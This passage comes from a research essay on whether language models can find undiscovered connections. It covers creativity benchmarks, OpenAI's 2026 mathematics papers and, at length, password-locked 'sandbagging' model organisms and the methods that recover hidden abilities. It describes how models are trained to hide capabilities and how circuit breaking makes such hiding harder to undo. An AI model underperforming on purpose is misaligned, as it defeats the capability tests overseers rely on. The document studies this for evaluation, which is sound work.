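where *u*ᵢ is the *i*th chain and *d*ᵢ is its distance from the most similar chain already counted, from 0 for a copy to 1 for something quite different. The factor γ, here 0.9, makes each further chain count for slightly less. Suppose a model offers two chains of quality 4 that are nearly identical, at a distance of 0.1, and a quite different one of quality 3. The scoring program counts a strong chain first, then the different one, then the near-copy, which gives 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 × 0.1, or about 7.0. The near-copy adds only 0.3.

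| Model | Average score | True, valid chains per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 12.0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 10.2 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, high effort | 5.4 | 3 |

The scale has no fixed maximum, so these scores rank the models without showing how close they are to the best possible answer. GPT-5 scored highest largely because it found more chains, while Gemini 3 Pro came second with a third as many. Extra thinking helped some models much more than others. GPT-5 mini wrote about twelve times as much text at high effort as at low effort, and its score rose by 3.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote twice as much and gained less than half a point. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, beat GPT-5 mini at medium effort. Telling a model to be creative made little difference,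 but showing it its earlier answers and asking again produced more distinctive chains.

The scores may also be too low for obscure connections. A language model checked the links, and when Wadhwa and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels, only about half of the links it rejected were false. CREATE is meant to reward obscure but true links, which a checker could easily reject as made up.

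CREATE shows that late-2025 models could find specific, varied and mostly factual links when the question gave a starting point and a target. Several of the most distinctive chains came from only one of the models tested, so asking more than one model also helps. But a chain of film credits implies nothing further, whereas the chain linking fish oil to Raynaud's disease through blood viscosity was important because it suggested a treatment.

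### Training on recombined material

Gwern imagined that companies would use the products of the loop as training data. In *Discovery by Dreaming* (July 2026), Zahn, Evans and Eagleman tested whether training on recombined material improves a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and mixed in synthetic paraphrases, alternative answers and borderline cases made from earlier material. By analogy with dreams, the mixture brought together subjects that would otherwise have appeared separately in training. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned without the synthetic examples.

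The mixed training raised accuracy on the researchers' own tasks by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the baseline across five runs. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the gain was 14.5 points, and every run improved. The researchers also ran several control experiments on their own tasks, changing the training material to find out what mattered.

| Synthetic material | Average gain over the baseline |
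|---|---|
| Intact | 5.6 points |
| Subjects paired at random | 1.7 points |
| Sentences in random order | 1.8 points |
| A quarter of the words replaced, deleted or added | 2.3 points |
| Half of the words replaced or added, none deleted | 5.5 points, but varying widely between runs |

Random pairings produced a smaller gain, which supports the claim that it matters which subjects are paired. The last row is hard to reconcile with that claim. If the model were learning from connections between subjects, replacing or adding that many words should have ruined most of those connections, yet the average gain hardly changed.

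Some of the improvement may have come from repairing damage done by fine-tuning, which had left the models prone to repeating the same lines. Zahn and colleagues attribute about 2.2 of the 5.6 points to less repetition. They also report that the models that gained 14.5 points were less accurate at mathematics overall than models trained with a smaller add-on, which gained little. The recombined material may therefore have protected mathematical ability that the rest of the training was damaging.

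The effect also appeared only under narrow conditions. It disappeared when the researchers doubled the length of training, and they found no gain in models with 70 or 72 billion weights. Among other small models, the same method helped Qwen 2.5 7B but harmed Mistral 7B.

The researchers also tested prompting without any training, putting 20 of the cross-subject examples into the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model. Its accuracy fell by 9.2 points, which they take as evidence that the benefit comes from changing the weights. But Kimi K2.6 scored 2.6 points higher with the same kind of prompt, a difference that could be chance, so the drop may be specific to DeepSeek. The experiment also changed both the model and the method, and training had not helped the larger models either, so it can't show that training works where prompting fails. Twenty unrelated examples before a question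 could simply be a distraction.

None of these tasks requires a discovery. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems with known answers. The researchers count their "robustness" questions as a test of transfer between subjects, but in the example they print, a user asks for help and then types only "hi".

Their second system, Sapience, comes from the company where Zahn works and is much closer to Gwern's loop. It stores scientific findings as separate claims, puts claims from different fields into one prompt, and has Claude Sonnet identify the mechanisms they share. A language model then judged whether the connections were genuine. It accepted all five of the true pairs of fields and at most one of five random pairs. But in another comparison it accepted nearly every connection, whether the claims came from different fields or the same one, so Zahn and colleagues withdrew an earlier headline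 result.

In another control, the verdicts depended heavily on which fields the researchers chose as unrelated. The judge called 47 percent of the connections between related fields genuine, and 44 percent of those between the fields first chosen as unrelated. The second figure fell to 9 percent only when the researchers used pairs as far apart as medieval history and the motion of galaxies.

They also tested the system on known historical discoveries, which Claude has very probably read about. They acknowledge that separating discovery from recall would require a time split. Without one, Sapience shows only that a model can connect claims it is given, which is prompted synthesis. More capable models do seem to be better at this. In a small test of new connections, a judge accepted none of 15 from Claude Haiku 4.5, four from Sonnet 4.6 and eight from Opus 4.7.

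### Recognising which ideas matter

Goedecke judged the ideas himself, a job Gwern gave to a second model. His first version generated ideas on any subject, and he often couldn't tell whether they were good. The valuable ones became obvious only when he switched to a problem he knew well. A few seemed new and promising to him, and he would pay for a tool about 30 percent better than his own.

In *ReMIND*, Sato (2026) used models to judge the ideas. One model wrote a cautious answer about two concepts and another wrote a much more random one. A third model judged the random answer and extracted its most novel idea, which the first model rewrote clearly. Sato chose the pairs of concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot cards. The judge gave most answers full marks for consistency, so it mainly filtered out answers in which it found no new idea. GPT-5.2 then scored the results for novelty,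 and good ideas emerged in only some runs. No person checked whether the judge and GPT-5.2 had recognised the right ideas.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which scientists rated hypotheses proposed by models. A model first extracted the central puzzle and its background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Other models then proposed hypotheses, and the researchers sent five of them to an author of each paper. In all, 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

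The 26 models that the title calls "contemporary" all date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. Nineteen were chat models that answered without reasoning first, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five were reasoning models (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1), and two were research agents that could search the web.

The chat models proposed very similar hypotheses. The reasoning models covered a wider range, and Bao and colleagues could not robustly conclude whether people's hypotheses varied even more. The title's claim that AI fails to diverge therefore fits the chat models better than the reasoning models. The other half of the title is better supported, because every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Journals publish few results of that kind,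 so the models were trained on few examples. However, the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors already knew their results.

The ratings were middling, and lowest in social science. The scientists rated only ideas from AI, so the ratings don't show that people would have done better. They are also weak evidence about distant connections, because each model received a puzzle that a scientist had already framed and did not have to draw on another field.

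The more serious problem for Gwern's loop is that models predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and an o4-mini research agent rated the same ideas, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models gave nearly every idea a score slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly changed this.

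Bao and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. The versions trained for biology and social science matched a scientist's ranking of two ideas in 62 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the field and the quality being rated. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which of two is better about 61 percent of the time. A loop could use such a model as its critic, but the model's choices would reflect the scientists' preferences. The scientists were most willing to adopt ideas that seemed likely to be true, cared less about novelty, and favoured ideas that resembled their own. Such a critic might well have rejected fish oil for Raynaud's disease, because the idea belonged to neither field's usual work.

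If one pair in a million led to something worthwhile, even a critic that accepted every good connection and only 1 percent of the bad ones would let through 10,000 bad ones for each good one. For half of the accepted ideas to be good, the critic could wrongly accept no more than about one worthless pair in a million, and language models that judge hypotheses can't yet come close to that. The loop would then combine the bad connections with one another. Gwern sees this danger and wonders whether an outside check should come before anything enters the store.

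## Open mathematical problems answered once a model was asked

Gwern's loop is much easier in mathematics, because mathematicians have already written down the questions and a computer can check many of the answers. That makes mathematics a good place to test Tabarrok's quip that models already had discoveries that nobody had asked for. If he was right, a model given a long list of unsolved problems should solve some with little further help. In October 2026, OpenAI published the results of a very similar experiment.

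### About 4,000 problems, mostly one prompt each

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. That is about 234 complete solutions, or 6 percent of all the problems.

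One paper contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find an answer even slightly better than a standard method provides. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

Another paper contains a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places all of them on the centre line, at 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. Earlier mathematicians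 had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing region at the edge.

The answers were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on each answer. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. That is consistent with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, which puts the cost of the tokens for ten solutions at about $2,000 in total. The three-hour average excludes the roughly 3,600 failures. If those took as long, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours of thinking, or 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress.

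A few of the papers were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It rules out natural-number solutions of *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ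 for *n* ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, and its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and even the corollary is an impressive result. A few more errors would hardly weaken Tabarrok's quip, since hundreds of new theorems would remain.

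### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, mathematicians were already studying a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that someone had found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others using only addition and multiplication. For a map *F*, the table *DF* lists how fast each output changes with each input, and its determinant, det *DF*, is non-zero wherever *F* can be undone locally. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), is that if det *DF* is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes *F* completely.

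A simple map shows what the conjecture predicts. Take

*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*)

Its determinant is 1 · 1 − 2*y* · 0 = 1 at every point. If the outputs are *u* and *v*, then *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*², so a polynomial map undoes it.

A counterexample must keep the determinant constant yet send two different inputs to the same output. Fable's counterexample showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that nobody is likely to have found it by brute force. To check it, a person computes one determinant and substitutes two points.

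The conjecture helps a solver by specifying exactly what kind of map would be a counterexample and how to recognise one. But it asserts that no such map exists, so a model inclined to agree with the question would have tried to prove it. It also doesn't suggest which polynomials to try. Since brute force is ruled out, the choice of polynomials must have come from some mathematical idea, either the model's own or one in the prompt.

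### Whether the answers were already there

The October release supports part of Tabarrok's quip. If a single prompt produced a theorem that specialists had sought for decades, the theorem had been missing partly because no one had asked a model for it. Some of the proofs also combine published ideas, much as Swanson connected two medical literatures.

Roman Sauer, a mathematician, gives the best example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work. Sauer found the trick and both papers in the model's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". If the prompts contained only the problems, the model chose his technique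 both times without being pointed to it. GIANTS leaves out this step of choosing what to combine, and no earlier experiment in this account shows a model doing it so well.

The zeta function result is similar. According to Leech and colleagues, its paper describes the contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though the model also had to prove a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

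But the questions were not new. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed one of them, the Unitary Synthesis Problem, in 2007, and anyone could have typed it into any chatbot since the first one appeared. Earlier models had read much of the same mathematics, but Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI systems struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. The premises and the questions were therefore available for years before a model produced the answers. Models produced them once they had become able to reason from the premises to the answers. In 2023, Amodei had already attributed the lack of discoveries to the models' level of skill.

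The time each answer took also suggests that the conclusion was not already stored, because a model should be able to give a stored conclusion at once. OpenAI's model needed the equivalent of three hours. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact, but here no document contained the proof for the model to recall. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games proof relies on "a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction unlike the codes that researchers in the area had used.

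Training would also have done little to reward working out such proofs beforehand, whereas it would have rewarded working out the location of City 50337. Inferring that the Jacobian conjecture is false would hardly help a model predict papers by people who did not know it. So the model probably derived nearly all of these results on request.

It is less clear how the model produced the proofs. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI did not describe its procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with Lean's help. OpenAI did disclose how many problems it tried, so Marcus overstates his case when he says nothing is known about the failure rate. But his main objection holds, because a single prompt to a single agent could still start a long series of failed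 attempts. OpenAI published prompts for only ten results, along with condensed summaries of the model's approach to each, which Leech and colleagues say the company wrongly calls reasoning traces.

Researchers with access to the model could test more directly for a stored verdict by asking it to say immediately, with no written reasoning, whether each conjecture is true, and only then letting it attempt a proof. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would call most of those conjectures true. If it picked out the false ones, it would have some grasp of the answer before it began to reason in writing, although it might have worked the answer out as it responded. The Unitary Synthesis Problem would be a good test case because the model's answer was the opposite of what Aaronson says most researchers expected.

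The 3,600 unsolved problems are weak evidence about the limits of what the model could derive, because only one procedure, with a limited amount of thinking, is known to have produced no result that OpenAI published. OpenAI says the result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it required far more than three hours of computation. More time might also produce answers to other problems.

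### What a list of open problems gives away

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, who quotes the statement, thinks this position is untenable because anyone is free to solve a published problem. Mathematicians had long been asking for these answers. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) lists five of the new results in percolation theory (the study of how things spread through random networks) that he tried and failed to obtain in the 1990s and early 2000s.

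The list therefore reflected decades of human judgment about which questions were worth the effort. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest in all of mathematics. They judge at least three to be at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours. This is impressive evidence of what the model can do with famous questions, but people had written those questions down before the model received them.

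A conjecture tells the model the conclusion or its opposite, whereas GIANTS supplied the premises. The model must then find everything that connects the conjecture to known mathematics. Being given the conclusion or its opposite would put the task at cue level 5, but guessing which is right is not enough, because the model must also produce a proof or a counterexample.

Some of the 722 papers may go beyond what OpenAI asked. Moshkovitz noticed that the release includes proofs of the conjecture's main applications that don't rely on the conjecture itself. The work on the zeta function also rules out Siegel zeros, a special kind of zero, which is a major result in its own right. These are the closest examples to conclusions the model volunteered, but they are closely related to the questions it was working on. Because so few prompts are public, it is also unclear which of these results somebody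 requested.

The papers also depend on one another. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) uses two other new results from the release, and four papers cite the work on the zeta function. A model's weights do not change between runs, so either one run produced several of these results, or a person or program passed earlier results to later runs, in which case the model started with more than the problem statement.

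### When the model has a goal but no stated problem

Much research begins with a goal rather than an exact claim. If someone asked the model behind the October papers to invent a better method of training AI, it would have no conjecture to prove and would have to choose which of countless possible changes to try. One failed step is enough to reject an attempted proof, but each trial of a training method would take time and money, and a small improvement could be due to chance. The October results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do at this task.

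Marcus has the same doubt about everything outside mathematics. He writes that the new system could be a step towards general AI, or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers.

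## Models with deliberately hidden abilities and the methods that recover them

When a model answers poorly, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have failed to elicit it. For example, OpenAI's model left about 3,600 mathematical problems unsolved, and nobody knew whether another procedure would have solved them. Researchers can remove this doubt by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without it. By entering the password, they can measure how well the model should perform if a recovery method succeeds.

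Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score a method by how much of the hidden ability it brings back:

*R* = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 30 percent when locked, 80 percent with the password and 70 percent after elicitation, *R* is 40/50, or 0.8. "Sandbagging" in the title is the field's word for underperforming on purpose. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have given a flaw to study it.

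*Password-locked models*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons to build such models. One is to find out how well tests work on models that "aren't trying". The other is to learn how well an organisation could hide what its model can do, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its cars.

### How few demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues founded this line of research with *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt. The ability is hidden if the tester doesn't know which prompt would work.

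Greenblatt and Roger's team hid an ability by training a strong model to give a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to write good code with the password and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model. The other tasks were competition mathematics, a multiple-choice exam, explaining the fault in a piece of code, and an artificial puzzle about applying functions in sequence. The team then fine-tuned the password-locked models on correct answers, without the password.

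For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred. According to the researchers, this is because a worked solution carries much more information than the letter of the right option, and a model can easily memorise a letter.

Unlocking one subject often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, a model fully recovered its ability in the other branches. Demonstrations of programming also helped with mathematics when the researchers had locked both, and this largely held even when each had its own password. On the exam, the results varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not deliberately locked were not very effective, partly because the lock had spread to that subject too.

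Recovery also depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When these came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 safety evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining faults in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the model better than the reference answers, so training it to imitate those answers could not fully restore its performance.

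The researchers also tried recovery without demonstrations, using only a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning of this kind can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives. The method recovered most of the programming ability, because the locked model still got some problems right. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitation of Pythia-1B was hardly ever right, and it failed when the researchers had locked a model into producing random text.

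These locks are probably easier to undo than any that arise naturally. A password is a simple rule, and the researchers had trained each model to be good at the task before hiding that ability, which kept it easy to recover. In a test with small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, but they all unlocked, and the amount of data was still small.

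### The Elicitation Game and more robust hiding

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several methods on the same locked models:

- **Few-shot prompting** puts solved examples in the prompt.
- **Prefilling** starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.
- **Activation steering** adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, like the one that can stand in for fine-tuning on City 50337.
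- **Fine-tuning** uses correct answers as the training examples.

According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

Hofstätter and colleagues also built a more robust lock. Ordinary locking trains a model to write worse answers when the password is missing. They added circuit breaking, which also trains the model's internal activity to differ in that case, so less of the original computation should remain for a prompt to recover.

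In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues published new runs on both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The base model was trained only to continue text, and the assistant was trained further to follow instructions.

| Method | Ordinary lock, base | Ordinary lock, assistant | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, assistant |
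|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

With circuit breaking, the five examples left accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Circuit breaking also stopped prefilling from working in the assistant, but not in the base model. Surprisingly, fine-tuning worked better against circuit breaking than against the weaker lock in both models.

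On the ordinary locks, fine-tuning scored far below prompting, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. The reason is probably that it had too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments, and if they used about as many here, that is far short of the few hundred that fine-tuning needed on multiple-choice questions in 2024. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between training runs. Results from their own method, in the last row, varied less. It trains only a few of the network's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, and picks the heads whose links with related heads weaken most when the model underperforms.

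Prompting was just as erratic in models that the researchers had merely instructed to answer badly. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge exam by 46 percentage points but lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. A tester who tries only one method on a model and gets a low score therefore learns very little about what the model can do.

### Why ordinary steering failed

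Le and colleagues found that steering can work if it sets a value instead of adding one. They compared a model's internal activity with and without the password and took the average difference as a direction, *v*. They then replaced the activity *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*

where *h*·*v* is how far the activity already lies along *v*, and *t* is how far it lies when the model is unlocked. In one small Qwen model, this position was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low as the researchers moved the position upwards, then rose steeply about 61 percent of the way, at roughly +31. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, stops short of that point and recovered only 26 percent of the hidden ability.

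On the models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the new method recovered 99 and 94 percent of the hidden performance in two Mistral models and 44 percent in Gemma 2 9B. It also recovered programming ability in three code models, though Le and colleagues had locked these themselves and the locks may have been weaker. A direction derived from school science questions also unlocked knowledge about biological and computer hazards. But the direction differed depending on whether a model underperformed because of its prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a direction from one kind of model did not unlock another.

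This method failed against circuit breaking because the model rewrites its activity again in later layers. Tan and colleagues solved this by saving the internal activity that the password produces and replaying it while the model answers a prompt without the password. This restored the full ability in all three models they tried, and the exact wording of the password mattered little. The result is good evidence that the ability was still there, but the technique is of limited use to a tester who doesn't have the password. Steering has a milder version of the same problem, since finding the direction requires a few examples of the model performing at full ability.

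### When elicitation puts an upper bound on risk

A score after elicitation is most useful as an upper bound, meaning that the model could not do much better in real use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer must show before treating a score this way. The developer replaces something it cannot trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measures that instead.

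If the concern is what people might do with the model, a team of testers can stand in for them. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably have more combined skill and time than all the lone attackers likely to use the model. The team can also read any new method that outsiders publish. It could not stand in for everyone who might work on a model whose weights are public, and a developer would have to repeat the test as methods improved.

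The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation in similar terms, as a way of modelling users who differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. Knowing the subject helps a user write the prompt and recognise a good answer. By this account, a model has a range of scores, one for each kind of user, and the range can be wide. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times the computing power would have. The Institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test answers out of the training material and report methods that failed.

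The model itself is the other concern in Redwood's argument, since it might do better in real use than it did in the test. Here the stand-in is a copy fine-tuned to do its best. The developer needs three things to be true:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training rewards it for doing better.
3. The training then removes the underperformance.

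Even random selection does not guarantee the first condition when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that underperforms on only one of the ten may never do so in training, and its low score on that task would then understate its ability. The second condition fails if people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best performance. Redwood Research adds that a model might do worse by copying human demonstrations than by using methods that suit it better.

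*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows that recovering a hidden ability can depend on which task the demonstrations come from. One group built five models, and another had to work out which ones were hiding an ability. One of the locked models, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, while another, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security challenges. A single correct demonstration from the task in question recovered the hidden ability in both. Demonstrations from most other tasks also worked on Cedar, but they did not improve Oak's performance on the security challenges.

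Training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. It had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but their training material was often much closer to the test.

Even when a demonstration worked, the improvement did not show how much the model had been hiding. Oak's score rose by about 35 points after fine-tuning, but by only 13 when it was given the password. Several models also became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always replied in the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the demonstration. A model with nothing hidden gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Partly because of such gains, the second group classified only two of the five models correctly, even after it was allowed to train them.

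When testers want an upper bound on a model's abilities, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, because a user with access to the weights could fine-tune the model the same way. But to claim that the model already had the ability, testers have to show that fine-tuning didn't teach it.

### From switched-off skills to missing inferences

A password-locked model is a poor analogy for one that nobody has seen connect magnesium with migraine. The researchers know the locked model has the skill because they observed it before locking the model and can restore it with the password. The other model may have only the premises and may never have computed the connection.

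Fine-tuning, the most reliable method, also stops working when nobody knows the answer yet. To fine-tune a model towards "magnesium might prevent some migraines", somebody has to write that answer down, so they must already have made the discovery. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this problem for open-ended research, where there may be no example answers to train on. They suggest reinforcement learning when people can at least judge the results. But judging a medical hypothesis may take a trial, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen the magnesium answer if the model never gives it.

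Researchers also cannot tell how much of the ability a method has missed. Calculating *R* requires the score with the password, and no password makes a model list every connection it could draw. Redwood points out more generally that a test of this kind can only show whether elicitation reaches a level of performance somebody has already observed. So a method that recovers 99 percent of a planted skill could recover any fraction of the inferences a model is able to make.

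### Training on known connections and testing on others

One reply is that researchers don't need the answer to the particular question. They can fine-tune a model on connections people have already found, then test it on others held out of training. If the model improves on the held-out connections, it has learned or recovered a general ability to connect facts, which it could then apply to questions nobody has answered.

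Two studies described earlier did something similar. GIANTS-4B became better at predicting later papers, including in fields it had not trained on. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts, and those models could combine new facts only by writing out the steps.

The locked models often recovered a switched-off skill after one demonstration, and after a few hundred at most in the 2024 study. By contrast, the models given pairs of invented facts still could not combine them without written steps after 450 demonstrated combinations. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but if these models had already formed the missing conclusions and merely failed to state them, that much practice would probably have brought out at least some. How quickly an ability appears is therefore a rough clue to whether the model already had it, provided that the demonstration doesn't contain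 the answer, as the noughts and crosses demonstration did.

One assumption behind the reply is that the model misses known and unknown connections for the same reason. But it might leave out familiar connections because it has learned to keep to the subject, and miss new ones because it can't work them out. Training on familiar connections would then fix only the first problem. With Oak, for example, practice on one task had no effect on another where the cause of failure was different.

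The training examples also have to require inference rather than recall. A model fine-tuned on Swanson's cases might just become more likely to repeat published ideas, so the researcher would need to apply a time split to the practice examples as well as the test, or use invented facts like those about Russ and Hay.

The connections people have found may not resemble the ones they haven't. People may have found the easier ones first, or those between fields whose members talk to each other. A good score on held-out examples would be evidence about further connections of that sort, but the researcher would have to extrapolate to harder or more distant ones. A poor score would not set an upper limit on how many of those the model holds, either.

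Even if all this holds, such training mostly measures what a model can derive on request. In GIANTS and in the experiment with invented facts, the test prompts named the facts or sources to combine. To measure volunteering, a researcher would have to fine-tune a model on general requests, such as one for an overview of migraine, with answers that include a relevant fact from another field. The researcher would then test the model on other topics and count false connections as well as true ones, because a model can learn to mention a mineral in every article about a disease. Success would show that the model can find connections without a cue in the prompt. But because the fine-tuning would have trained the model to look for connections, success could not show that the original model had already drawn those conclusions without volunteering them.

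A password lock could at least let researchers know exactly which of these connections a model can volunteer, as they now know which programs a locked model can write. They could take a model that includes such connections in its overviews, train it to leave them out unless the prompt contains a password, and then measure how many demonstrations on some topics are needed to bring them back on others.

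## Dangerous-capability tests that supply the question

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help in causing large-scale harm. Unlike researchers who lock an ability behind a password, the developer of a new model doesn't know what it might be able to do, so testers have to think of dangerous tasks and see how well the model performs them. Each task starts from a question or goal that a tester chose, and the score mostly measures what the model can derive on request. The score doesn't show whether the model would suggest a dangerous idea to someone who had never thought of it, or how much the model could help someone who asked a better question than the tester did.

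Biological and chemical weapons are a useful case because Anthropic describes its tests for them at length in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could use it for work that otherwise requires one of a few world-leading specialists.

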